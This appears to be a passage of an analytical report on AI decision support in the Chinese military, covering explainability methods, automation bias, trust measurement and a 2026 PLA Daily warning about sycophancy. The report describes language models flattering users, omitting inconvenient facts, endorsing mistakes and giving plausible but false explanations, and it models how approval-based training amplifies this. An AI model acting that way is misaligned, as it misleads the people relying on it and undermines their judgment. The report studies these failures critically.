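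WarGraph turns the map into a network of connected points. Each hexagon has a height, a terrain type and entries for cover, roads and rivers. Each unit has a side, a type, armour and a speed. Links between the points record relations such as which units can see or strike each other. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, tracks how these relations change during the game and gives each moment an attention weight. Chen and colleagues treat the moments with the highest weights as the key ones.

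The researchers report that WarGraph predicted the winner with 90.91% accuracy, about nine percentage points better than the other models. Nearly all the accuracies in the paper are multiples of 1/22, which suggests that they tested the models on 22 games. If so, WarGraph predicted 20 games correctly and the next-best model 18, a lead of only two games. WarGraph's accuracy also fell to 81.82% under some training settings, and under one of them it only matched another model.

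Chen and colleagues checked the explanations by plotting the attention weights, and concluded that the model had captured the key moments. A high weight indicates that the model drew heavily on a moment, but it doesn't prove that the prediction would have changed without it. Deleting the moment and running the model again would be a stronger test. The explanation would be more useful to an instructor reviewing a finished game than to a commander who must decide quickly, because it identifies turning points but doesn't recommend what to do at them.

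PLA researchers are developing explanation methods of their own. In *Unraveling Explainable Reinforcement Learning Using Behavior Tree Structures*, Wan, Liu and two colleagues, all at NUDT or the Academy of Military Science, argue that a decision tree gives the same explanation at every moment, although many tasks unfold in stages. They propose using a behaviour tree instead, which combines conditions and actions in sequence and can give a different explanation at each stage.

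The researchers first run a trained network and record each situation, the value the network assigns to each possible action, the action it chooses, the reward and the situation that follows. A clustering algorithm then groups the situations by how they are changing, which separates a column approaching a bridge from one retreating from it, even if both are at the same spot on the map. The boundaries of each group become conditions in a decision tree. Finally, they test the finished trees, weighing performance against size.

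Their worked example is an Atari bowling game. One branch of the tree continues the movement while the ball stays within ten pixels of the centre line, and other branches correct its position when it strays further. Anyone could read these rules quickly. Wan and colleagues report that their trees beat existing tree methods in transparency, trustworthiness and performance across six benchmark environments. The work is good evidence that some PLA researchers take explanation seriously as a technical problem, but very weak evidence about explaining command decisions. A river crossing involves far more relevant variables than a bowling game, and an enemy interferes with them.

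### How explanations go wrong

A simple model that explains a complex one may describe it wrongly. *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the state-owned electronics group CETC and Zhejiang University, compares a decision tree with the more complex software it is meant to explain in simulated air combat. The tree uses 16 inputs, including whether a missile is attacking the aircraft and how far away the enemy is, to choose a manoeuvre, a radar setting and whether to fire or wait. Against the same expert-designed opponent, the original software won 88 fights, drew 8 and lost 4, while the decision tree won 86, drew 5 and lost 9.

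The explainable decision tree wins about as often as the original software but loses more than twice as often. Chance could account for the difference in losses if each record covers only 100 fights. If the difference is real, its effect depends on how an air force uses the tree. If the tree controls the aircraft, its rules are the true reasons for each action, but the air force suffers the extra losses. If the original software keeps control and the tree only supplies explanations, the pilot avoids those losses but gets a wrong explanation whenever the tree would have acted differently, which may well be when the pilot is in danger.

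An explanation can also describe the model correctly and still rest on bad information. Wang and colleagues tested the software with incomplete information. It lost 4% of its fights when they filled the gaps with the previous reading or the starting value, and 15% when they filled them with zeros. Reusing old readings is therefore the better engineering choice, but a tree could then correctly show that the software turned because of the enemy's distance, even though that distance was out of date. The commander would face the same problem with a two-day-old image of the bridge.

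Language models make such faults harder to notice because they write so well. *大小模型协同驱动的舰载机消防特情可解释应急决策方法*, a paper on fires among carrier aircraft, addresses the concern that commanders don't trust a black box because they cannot understand it. A small model first separates the purposes behind a response, such as controlling risk or allocating resources, and recommends measures. A large language model then turns the recommendations into a clear plan with reasons. The combined system increased the share of correct responses that appear in its top seven suggestions by 5.8%. Its explanations also scored higher than those of language models of the same size on automatic measures of text quality such as GPTScore and BERTScore.

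Those scores suggest that the text is consistent and reasonable, but not that it gives the small model's actual reasons. If the small model recommended moving an aircraft because of an accidental pattern in its training data, the language model could still supply a good firefighting reason. The commander would then accept the recommendation for a reason unrelated to how the system reached it, and the same pattern might produce a terrible recommendation at the next fire.

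Explanations are also hard to check against one another. Duan writes that explanations based on human concepts may each make sense but cannot corroborate one another, while mathematical ones depend on assumptions and lack a common framework. Li, Fei and colleagues note in *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, a paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology, that some methods rely on external data and so interpret a model only indirectly. If one method identifies a bridge as the main reason for a recommendation and another identifies enemy artillery, a commander cannot quickly tell which is right.

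Many explanations are also more useful to engineers than to the people who operate the software. Xiong and colleagues set out to help pilots, but the only concrete use their abstract gives is rebuilding the software's inputs. *基于可解释分层强化学习的防空反导策略优化*, a paper on air and missile defence, feeds explanations back into the training of the software. It uses LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case, and Grad-CAM, which traces which parts of the input most affected an output. Both can help an engineer find a fault, but they are of little use to a missile-defence officer during an attack.

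A brigade commander has more time, but he still can't read much in ten minutes. A decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can have 1,024 endings, but he would need only the path that led to his recommendation. Even that path could be hard to follow if its conditions are numerical limits on quantities he doesn't normally use. Shortening the explanation makes it easier to read but leaves out conditions that may matter.

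### Does a commander need an explanation?

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that people overrate explanation. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI, and their users only need to predict when they will work. Wood accepts that some advanced systems will be opaque, but thinks explanation mainly helps the engineers who design and repair them. Soldiers learn in training when a weapon works and when it doesn't, and don't need to understand why as an engineer would. Wood compares advanced AI to animals in combat roles, which soldiers rely on without being able to fully explain their behaviour.

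On this view, an army should focus on reliable behaviour and on training people together with their machines. Wood also fears that explainability could do harm, because an explainable system may seem safer than it is, and officials may treat explainability as a formality and neglect the teamwork that would protect soldiers. The carrier-fire paper shows how this could happen, because its explanations scored well on measures that cannot detect a false reason.

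The argument works best for weapons that act within seconds, where nobody has time to read an explanation, and is weaker for software that recommends plans. A soldier who can predict what a missile will hit knows most of what he needs to know, but a commander who can predict that the software will recommend the northern bridge still doesn't know whether to cross it. He also has information of his own, which he can combine with the recommendation only if he knows what information it already reflects. For example, if a scout has reported damage to the northern bridge, the commander should count it against that bridge only if the software's ranking doesn't already include the report.

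The comparison with animals also has limits, because a handler can work with the same dog for years, while engineers can retrain a network overnight and change its behaviour in ways its users have never seen. Some evidence suggests that seeing a machine's reasoning helps. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), a NATO paper, cites research in which Go players made better decisions with access to AlphaGo's reasoning. However, the comparison group had no AI at all, so the benefit may have come from AlphaGo's advice rather than its reasoning.

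Wood's position is closer to this reply than it first appears. He wants anyone who supervises an autonomous aircraft to understand the system and the situation well enough to judge its reliability and stop it if necessary. For a staff system, the commander would need to know, among other things, what information it used and under what conditions it has worked before, but not how its network works internally.

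He also needs that information to use test results. Suppose the software was tested on simulated crossings with fresh images of the bridges and failed in only 2% of them. That figure is more useful to him than any chart of Shapley values if his crossing resembles the simulated ones. If an explanation shows him that the image of the northern bridge is two days old, he knows that the 2% figure doesn't apply to his crossing.

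## Overreliance on machine advice and flattery by language models

A commander can know that an image of a bridge is two days old and still send his column there because the software recommends it. Researchers have identified several causes of such overreliance, but mostly in studies done outside China, often in civilian settings. Chinese military authors tend to warn against dependence on AI without saying much about how that dependence develops. The main exception is a PLA Daily article of June 2026 on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

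### How overreliance arises

Checking a recommendation takes time that a commander may not have. If he needs eight of his ten minutes to reach the scout again and question him, he has two left to choose a crossing and issue orders. Kahn and colleagues write that time constraints, workload, stress and task difficulty can worsen automation bias but can also reduce it. For example, a hurried commander may ignore the recommendation and repeat what worked in his last exercise. The PLA writers who stress speed, such as Dong Jianmin, cite it as a reason to adopt the software.

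People also become less vigilant when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot driving software in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks, a driver using Autopilot died in the first fatal American crash involving the system. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

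A short run of successes can make software seem more reliable than it is. Software that fails on one crossing in 20 still has a 36% chance of getting through 20 exercises without a mistake. People can also carry trust from one system to another. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used more capable automation then trusted other systems just as much. An officer used to a good commercial language model might similarly expect too much of a weaker military one. This cause of overreliance comes from the general literature, not from PLA writing.

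A display that shows only one answer hides how close the alternatives were. Suppose the software scores the northern plan at 0.81 and the southern plan at 0.80. The commander would probably take the scout's report more seriously if he saw both scores than if he saw only the northern plan. Poor displays can mislead even highly trained people. Kahn and colleagues conclude from accidents with Airbus and Boeing aircraft that interfaces contribute to automation bias among pilots.

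A 2026 PLA Daily article on uncertainty in command accepts that AI has made the battlefield more transparent by improving perception, calculation and precision. However, it argues that AI has made uncertainty less visible and embedded it in every link of the command process, rather than removing it. A clean ranking based on an old image would be an example.

Another cause is loss of practice. An officer who always starts from the machine's plan makes fewer plans of his own and may become worse at recognizing a bad one. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) raises a related concern about the Pentagon, citing research suggesting that language-model tools can undermine human thought and communication. The PLA has particular reason to worry because, long before such tools existed, its leaders were complaining that some commanders could not make operational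 decisions.

Finally, an officer may follow advice that he thinks is slightly worse for his troops because following it is safer for his career. If he loses vehicles at the recommended bridge, he can point to the recommendation, but if he overrides it and loses them at the southern crossing, he has only his own judgment to defend.

Organizations can also trust a machine over people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on the system accepted its errors despite substantial contrary evidence, even though this meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

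Chinese military authors write at length about responsibility, but mostly about who answers for a disaster afterwards. Wu and Qiao feared that responsibility would become diffuse, and Jiang Bin, the defence ministry spokesman, said when criticising the United States that too much AI influence over decisions in war erodes accountability. Neither was claiming that officers will follow machines to protect themselves. PLA Daily's usual position would in principle deny them that protection. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* cites a 2025 article in the newspaper saying that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

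A military's rules can strengthen or weaken these pressures. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile-defence systems and find that the Army's management of Patriot favoured the machine, while the Navy's management of AEGIS favoured the human. They attribute such differences to training, doctrine and procedure. Favouring the human can also cause harm, as bias against the automation did in their AEGIS case.

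### Chinese warnings about dependence

The clearest early warning from PLA-affiliated authors is a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in Foreign Affairs Review, a Chinese international relations journal. Bresnick, whose sample includes the article, cites it on both automation bias and inadvertent escalation, in which states move towards war without intending to.

Overreliance could lead to escalation. Suppose one country's warning software classifies a neighbour's routine exercise as preparation for an attack, and officers accept this and put their own missile units on alert. The neighbour's software detects the alert and also classifies it as preparation for an attack, so the neighbour's officers raise their readiness too. Each side's response now seems to confirm that the other side's software was right. A careful officer on either side could stop this by asking what else might explain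 the first signal, but he would have to doubt the software when doing so seems most dangerous.

A brigade commander who trusts the wrong bridge may lose a column, but a false warning between nuclear powers could do far more harm. The article is good evidence that PLA-affiliated researchers recognized automation bias by 2022, but because it addresses a different problem, it is weaker evidence about how they expected commanders to use planning software.

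PLA Daily has also warned about dependence in more general terms. *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), published in the Indian magazine The Week, reports a PLA Daily article that called for AI to guide human decisions without replacing them, because AI lacks self-awareness. "Over-reliance" is The Week's term for the danger. The argument concerns what machines cannot do, and it does little to explain why an officer who knows these limits would still depend on one, as McNeill did when he read emails at the wheel despite knowing that he was not supposed to.

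### The June 2026 article on sycophancy

On 9 June 2026 PLA Daily published an article that called the tendency of AI models to cater to their users a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems, according to Liu's South China Morning Post report, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. Spinak points out in *Sycophancy in AI* that the model makes no conscious choice to do this, so "flattery" is only a metaphor.

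The article attributes models' flattery to how engineers train them and the feedback people give them. According to Liu, it argues that these models reinforce their users' prejudices and create "information cocoons", in which people mostly see information that fits what they already believe. The models can also distort assessments and ignore alternatives to justify a choice the user has already made.

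The article names intelligence assessment, command and control, and wargaming as areas at risk. In intelligence, an analyst who expects an attack from the north might get a summary that overweights radio traffic from the north. In command, the assistant might supply reasons for the crossing the commander already prefers. Wargaming may be the most vulnerable, because its purpose is to find faults in a plan. If the staff tell a model that the enemy withdraws when outflanked, the model may play an enemy that withdraws, and the plan will succeed. The article warns of tactical and strategic miscalculation, greater losses and more collateral damage.

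AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian account that draws on the Times of India, also reports a warning that, over the longer term, people will check AI output less, which would make the army worse at finding and correcting its mistakes. The PLA article it covers apparently compares the effect on a commander's independent judgment and resolve to a cognitive weapon that causes a "soft death". This is the closest any of these PLA texts comes to naming loss of practice. Ordinary model training can produce sycophancy without an enemy's involvement, although the word "weapon" suggests an attacker.

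Some foreign coverage overstated the article's authority. Sputnik Arabic, relying on the South China Morning Post, attributed the warning to the Chinese army itself. Publication of a single article in PLA Daily doesn't show that the high command has adopted its proposed remedies, and repetition by other outlets isn't independent confirmation.

The concern applies to tools that the PLA appears to be acquiring. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, concludes that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. It also concludes that the PLA and the defence industry have very likely adapted foreign and domestic language models for this purpose. Some of these tools can reportedly answer questions and make recommendations, so a sycophantic model would have many opportunities to agree with its users.

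Sycophancy differs from fabrication, often called hallucination (幻觉), in which a model makes something up, such as a bridge inspection that never took place. A model can flatter a commander without fabricating anything, by leaving out inconvenient facts, and it can also fabricate facts that nobody wanted to hear. The accounts of the June article describe models that alter facts and endorse errors to suit their users, but they do not treat fabrication as a separate danger. The study in War on the Rocks searched PLA Daily for concerns about "fabricated data", but that phrase could equally cover false reports written by people.

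### How training on approval produces agreement

A language model first learns to continue human text. Such text tends to be affirming and to avoid confrontation, according to a summary by the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law. Engineers then commonly use human ratings to make the model more helpful. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings.

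The ratings measure what people approve of, which matches the truth only as far as the raters can recognize it. According to the Asser Institute's summary, evaluators and users give better ratings to answers that fit their own beliefs. Rewarding agreement also rewards accuracy when the user is right, but when the user is wrong and the rater cannot tell, it can reward a false answer.

Suppose raters choose between an answer that agrees with a user's mistake and one that corrects it. They spot the mistake in 30% of cases and then always choose the correction. In the other 70%, they choose the agreeable answer 80% of the time. Raters therefore choose the agreeable answer in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of comparisons, although it is always wrong.

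Training can turn this small preference into a strong habit. In the standard mathematical model, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Engineers usually also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty is:

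final odds of agreeing = original odds × (odds that raters prefer agreement)^(1/β)

Here the odds that raters prefer agreement are 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27. If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 0.1, its final odds of agreeing are about 1.27 to the tenth power, or 11 to 1. It endorses the user's mistake in about 92% of cases, though raters preferred agreement only 56% of the time. A heavier penalty (a larger β) would weaken the effect.

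By the same calculation, raters who spot more mistakes would help. If they spotted the mistake in half the cases, the agreeable answer would win only 40% of the comparisons, and the trained model would endorse the mistake less than 2% of the time. With these invented figures, the tipping point comes when raters spot 37.5% of mistakes. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows why a modest difference in raters' knowledge can have a large effect.

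Military questions are hard for raters because few people can tell whether an enemy battalion is preparing to attack or bluffing. Li Bo-xia and his co-authors doubted that anyone could label battle data reliably, and a rater choosing between two assessments of a battle faces much the same difficulty. A model that an army adapts from a commercial one may also retain a tendency to agree with users, learned from civilians.

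### A leading question at the river

Suppose the brigade commander has heard the scout's report and now puts the chance that the northern bridge will hold at 70%. He wants to use it because the southern route would take two hours longer. He writes to the staff's language model, "The northern bridge will hold, and the scout is new. Confirm that we can cross tonight." He could have asked, "What condition is the northern bridge in, and what is the evidence?"

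His question contains the answer he wants and a reason to dismiss the contrary evidence. A sycophantic model can satisfy him using only true statements. Its answer might include that the latest image shows the bridge intact, that the bridge's load limit exceeds the weight of his vehicles and that first reports from the front are often mistaken, but omit the age of the image.

How much should this reassure him? The table uses invented rates to compare the two questions.

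| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Model endorses the bridge if it will hold | 90% | 98% |
| Model endorses the bridge if it will not hold | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that the bridge will hold, given an endorsement | 91% | 72% |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence. For the leading question, this gives (0.7 × 0.98) / (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90) = 72%. The endorsement should barely raise the commander's confidence, because he would probably have received it whatever the bridge's condition. If he takes it for an independent assessment, he will act as though the chance were 91%.

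The mistake can then spread through the headquarters. If the commander writes in his orders that the AI assessment supports the northern crossing, his staff will see the commander and the model as two sources that agree, when the model has only repeated his opinion. An officer who later asks the same model to plan artillery support for "the confirmed northern crossing" passes the assumption on, and the model is even less likely to flag it.

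In ordinary automation bias, the commander trusts the machine so much that he gives up his own judgment or the scout's. When a language model flatters him, he relies too much on his own view, which the model repeats with better wording and more detail. An observer who saw only the outcome would find it hard to tell which error had occurred, since the column drives onto the damaged bridge in both cases.

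The usual protections against automation bias work less well against a model that flatters its user. An officer with algorithm aversion is fairly safe from automation bias because he rejects advice that contradicts him. He has no such protection against a model that agrees with him, and may even start to trust it because it seems to share his judgment. Keeping a human in charge doesn't help if the mistake began with him. A log of decisions could make things look better than they are, because it would show no overrides if the model only repeated the commander's opinion.

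Sycophancy also defeats one of the main purposes of the software. The PLA wants machine advice partly to help commanders who cannot judge a situation, but the quality of a sycophantic model's advice depends on the judgment of the person asking, so these commanders would get plans that repeat their own mistakes in a more polished form.

### Remedies in PLA Daily and in Kwik's study

The June article proposes changes to models, procedures and training. According to AGC Communication News, it calls for military models that put factual accuracy, objectivity and explainability first. Before deployment, the models would undergo "anti-sycophancy" training and tests of whether they stick to the facts under pressure.

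Evaluators could run such a test by asking each question in several ways. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly when the wording is neutral, but only 40 when the user hints at a wrong answer. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this drop. Evaluators should also hint at right answers, because a model that always contradicts the user would pass a test that used only hints at wrong answers.

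In command and intelligence work, the article would require AI systems to present their main assumptions, contrary evidence, alternative scenarios, a risk assessment and evidence that people can check. This would help the brigade commander, because the contrary evidence should include the scout's report and the evidence he can check should include the date of the image. But a model can meet such a requirement with objections that are easy to dismiss. Evidence that the commander can check protects him more than a list of alternatives, because he can judge its strength without relying on the model.

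The article also recommends, as standard procedure, cross-checks between several models, wargames against an opponent and human oversight. But adding a second model would help the commander less than rewording his question if both models receive the same leading one. At the rates in the table, two models that make mistakes independently would both endorse a damaged bridge 81% of the time after the leading question and 4% after the neutral one. In practice, models with similar training are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so both figures would probably be higher.

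Human oversight has a similar weakness. Sputnik Arabic reports that the article recommends that people keep the final decision and learn to think critically about AI output. The best reviewer would be someone who doesn't know which bridge the commander prefers or who is willing to contradict him. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) claims that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders, and if so, such reviewers may be scarce.

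Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, had made many of the same points a year earlier in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), published in the journal Global Policy. He expects sycophancy to worsen users' existing biases in the short term and to make whole organizations trust AI too much in the long term. The second effect is plausible because a machine that agrees with its users seems reliable to people who believe they are right. Like the PLA Daily article, the paper is theoretical and does not report how sycophantic models have affected real headquarters.

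Kwik's concern is partly legal. In one of his examples, an officer receives a model's assessment that a target is clear of civilians, although a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. PLA Daily also mentions collateral damage but gives more attention to the quality of command. The two largely agree on causes and remedies, but this doesn't show that PLA Daily borrowed from Kwik, since both describe a problem that is well known in computer science.

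They differ more on what users should do. Kwik argues that engineers can never fully remove sycophancy through design, so armies also need to train users and adopt procedures that limit the damage it causes. The Asser Institute's summary says that officers could learn to avoid wording known to trigger agreement. This advice is more specific than PLA Daily's call for critical thinking and addresses the commander's actual mistake at the river. Officers would find it hard to follow under pressure, because a commander who has nearly made up his mind will naturally write as if he already has.

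The technical remedy also has a limit. The summary suggests that engineers penalize answers that conform to the user's view when those answers are inaccurate. The accuracy condition matters because a model trained to avoid all agreement would contradict commanders who were right. But engineers can apply it only if they know which answers are accurate. They can check an answer about a bridge's load limit, but they may not learn whether an answer about an enemy's intentions was accurate until after the battle, if ever.

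## How trust is measured and what experiments have found

Chinese authors mostly argue about what commanders would do with machine advice. Experiments can show what people do with it, but the results depend on what researchers measure. An officer can praise a system in a questionnaire but ignore its advice in an exercise, or follow the advice every time despite distrusting the system.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

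The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. Xie and Zhou, who proposed the model of two-way trust, reviewed 134 papers on the subject. They describe a widely used six-item scale for a person's general tendency to trust machines and a 12-item scale for trust in automated systems. Researchers can also measure algorithm aversion this way. Reich and colleagues asked people whether they would trust a human or an algorithm more to predict personality traits, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (algorithm).

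Such answers are easy to compare but obscure much of what the respondent thinks. The brigade commander might give his planning software five out of seven because its timings are good, even though he doubts its data on bridges. He may also hesitate to give it a low score in an army whose leaders have made intelligentization a priority.

Researchers can instead watch what people do. Xie and Zhou list several measures: how often people adopt a system's advice, how long they hesitate, how often they intervene and how closely they monitor the system. In one useful design, people give an answer before they see the advice and can change it afterwards. If the commander first picks the southern crossing and switches when the software recommends the northern bridge, the advice probably influenced him. If he answers only after seeing the recommendation and accepts it, he may have already preferred the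 northern bridge.

Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance, brain activity and eye movements. They record changes from moment to moment without interrupting the person being measured, but each signal has many possible causes. According to Xie and Zhou, a driver who looks back at the road may distrust a self-driving car, but researchers also use gaze data to detect fatigue and mental load. Some researchers treat a slow takeover of the wheel as a sign of trust, although the driver may be tired. At the river, enemy artillery would affect the commander's pulse more than his trust in the software would.

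Newer methods use machine learning to estimate trust from a combination of signals. These models need training examples in which a person's trust in the machine has already been measured. If it was measured by questionnaire, the questionnaire's faults carry over into the model's estimates. *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024) notes that ways of measuring trust have multiplied over the past decade, while researchers have paid little attention to how well they work in operational settings.

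### When a machine rates its operator

Xie and Zhou divide trust into disposition, perception and behaviour, and apply all three to both the person and the machine. A person's disposition is how much he trusts a system before using it, and algorithm aversion lowers this trust. Perception covers how well he thinks the machine performs and whether he thinks it trusts him. Behaviour means relying on the machine, cooperating with it or taking its advice.

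A machine's disposition to trust starts with its designers' assumptions about users, and the software can revise that disposition as it observes them. Xie and Zhou argue that software can estimate how reliable a person is and act on the estimate, and that people will read its actions as signs of trust or distrust. They leave open whether a machine can truly trust anyone.

Xie and Zhou describe an experiment by Jorge and colleagues that shows how software might make such an estimate. People searched for goods in a virtual supermarket alongside an AI. The researchers scored ability by how many items a person found in a given time, goodwill by willingness to cooperate with the AI, and integrity by how often the person lied to it. Tesla's safety score for drivers is a similar commercial measure, based on habits such as hard braking and following too closely.

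A staff system could keep a similar record of a commander. Suppose that over 50 exercises his corrections to the software were usually right about bridges and usually wrong about travel times. The software could then accept his correction about the northern bridge at once, but prompt him to confirm a change to the timetable. Tracking his accuracy by subject would be more useful than giving him a single overall score.

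It would also be easy to get wrong. If designers count every override as a mistake, the commander's score falls when he correctly rejects the damaged bridge. A score for willingness to cooperate has the same problem, because it marks an officer as uncooperative when he believes his scout over the machine. A fair rating requires data on how his decisions turned out, and there is rarely any evidence of what would have happened at the other crossing.

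Xie and Zhou take their examples from driving and civil aviation, where the case for machine judgment is stronger than it is in planning an attack. A pilot in shock may lose track of what his aircraft is doing, and an automatic system can compare the aircraft's speed and height with known limits before it intervenes. There are no comparable limits for judging an unusual plan of attack.

When a machine rates people, this can also change how they treat it. In experiments with self-driving cars and other AI, Xie and colleagues found that people whose suggestions a machine rejected felt that it didn't trust them and became less willing to use it. A staff system that challenged its commander too often might therefore go unused, an outcome that many Chinese authors blame on opaque models.

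### Counting good and bad overrides

A trust score can't show whether a commander used advice well, and neither can a count of his overrides. A better measure subtracts the overrides that did harm from those that helped:

net gain = errors corrected by override − correct advice spoiled by override

Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two options, and gets 80 right. The table compares four commanders.

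| Commander | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct advice spoiled | Net gain | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Overrides selectively | 20 | 12 | 8 | +4 | 84 |
| Overrides at random | 20 | 4 | 16 | −12 | 68 |
| Overrides rarely | 6 | 5 | 1 | +4 | 84 |

The commander who overrides at random gets about 68 decisions right, because only about one in five of the recommendations he rejects is wrong. He and the selective commander override equally often, so they would look the same in a log that recorded only the number of overrides.

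When there are two options, overriding the software improves results only if the software was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. This gets harder as the software improves, so habits that worked with an old version can do harm with a new one. If the software were right 95 times out of 100, a commander who overrode 20 recommendations would make at most 85 right decisions, even if he caught all five errors.

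The simple count has limits. With three crossings to choose from, a commander can reject a bad one and pick another bad one, so only overrides that lead to a right answer should count as corrections. Some mistakes are also worse than others. If losing a column is 20 times as bad as a needless detour, a commander who takes 19 needless detours to avoid one collapsed bridge still does slightly better overall, though his net gain on the simple count is −18.

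Researchers also need to know how the commander would have done alone. If he would have made 90 right decisions without the software, making 84 with it is a poor result, despite the positive net gain. They also need to know which decisions were right, and this is seldom known in war.

### Chinese experiments

A limited search found no published experiment in which PLA commanders, staff officers or cadets received machine advice and chose whether to follow it. The PLA may have run some and kept the results secret. The closest Chinese work is on drivers and aircraft operators.

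*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance*, from Beijing Jiaotong University, reports an experiment in which participants handled several tasks at once on a computer with the help of automation. The researchers varied how often and how badly the automation failed, across four levels, and tracked the participants' eyes. They link failures to worse performance, a heavier workload and lower trust. A drone operator may notice a failure within seconds, whereas a commander who rejects a plan may never learn whether it would have worked.

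Researchers at Beihang University are looking for better physiological markers of trust in automation. *Sensitive physiological feature analysis related to human–automation trust assessment and discrimination* (2026), which The Aeronautical Journal has accepted, uses brain-activity recordings, eye tracking and optical measurements of blood oxygen in the brain. Its keywords include flight safety.

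Chinese universities therefore have the equipment and methods to study military decisions. Without published results from PLA officers, the best tests of the two Chinese fears come from foreign militaries.

### Cadets at West Point

The American experiment was first run as a survey of civilians, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including 1,000 from Chinese cities, were asked to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more, with seven or ten seconds to decide and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In most of these rounds, people gave a first answer, then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether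 its advice was right.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers in an estimated 20% of rounds with machine advice, compared with 25% for those with moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They also found that the description of testing made a substantial difference only to people with above-average trust in AI. This counts against the expectation of some Chinese authors that testing will win over sceptics, although one sentence in a survey is much less persuasive than a proper test report.

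Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 took part, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study doesn't test Chinese soldiers, though the survey pool included urban Chinese adults. The main text doesn't give the number of Chinese respondents among the 702 or report their results separately.

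| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Changed answer after advice from any source | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong machine advice, as a share of easier rounds with machine advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed machine advice when it was wrong, adjusted estimate for easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct machine advice, as a share of easier rounds with machine advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

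The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, although the two groups reported almost the same trust in AI. Their opinions differed in ways the average trust score did not show. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. Cadets were also more likely to call AI both beneficial and dangerous, and these answers have opposite effects on a trust score.

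It is less clear why the cadets did better. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline, but the study had no untrained cadets for comparison. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think training is a likely cause but accept that they can't prove it.

A difference in skill could also explain the gap between the groups. The civilians barely beat guessing in practice, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend his first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice results, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. Timing is another possible cause, because the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. By then many cadets had probably seen a chatbot give a confident wrong answer. The researchers argue that the delay doesn't matter because the identification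 task hasn't changed, but people's wariness of AI may have changed.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was human or machine made no significant difference. The researchers see the effect of testing as justified confidence. The cadets responded reasonably to the description, but in this experiment it was unrelated to accuracy, because advisers described as extensively tested were as likely to be wrong as the others. A supplier that exaggerated its testing would presumably have got the same response.

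The study reports that cadets rejected good advice in about 44% of rounds and accepted bad advice in 4%, but this comparison is probably misleading. The study apparently counted it as algorithm aversion when a cadet was right, the machine agreed and he kept his answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and machine advice in four rounds out of nine, we would expect about 524 rounds with machine advice. The results cover 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer.

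A more useful comparison is net gain, the number of answers that the machine's advice corrected minus the number it spoiled. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets received correct advice 258 times. The study counts 229 of these as aversion, which leaves 29 in which a cadet switched to the right answer. Wrong advice spoiled 20 answers, so the cadets gained about nine right answers. The same calculation for the civilians gives 78 corrected answers and 143 spoiled ones, a loss of 65 over 1,592 rounds. The cadets' small gain could be due to chance, but the civilians' loss probably isn't.

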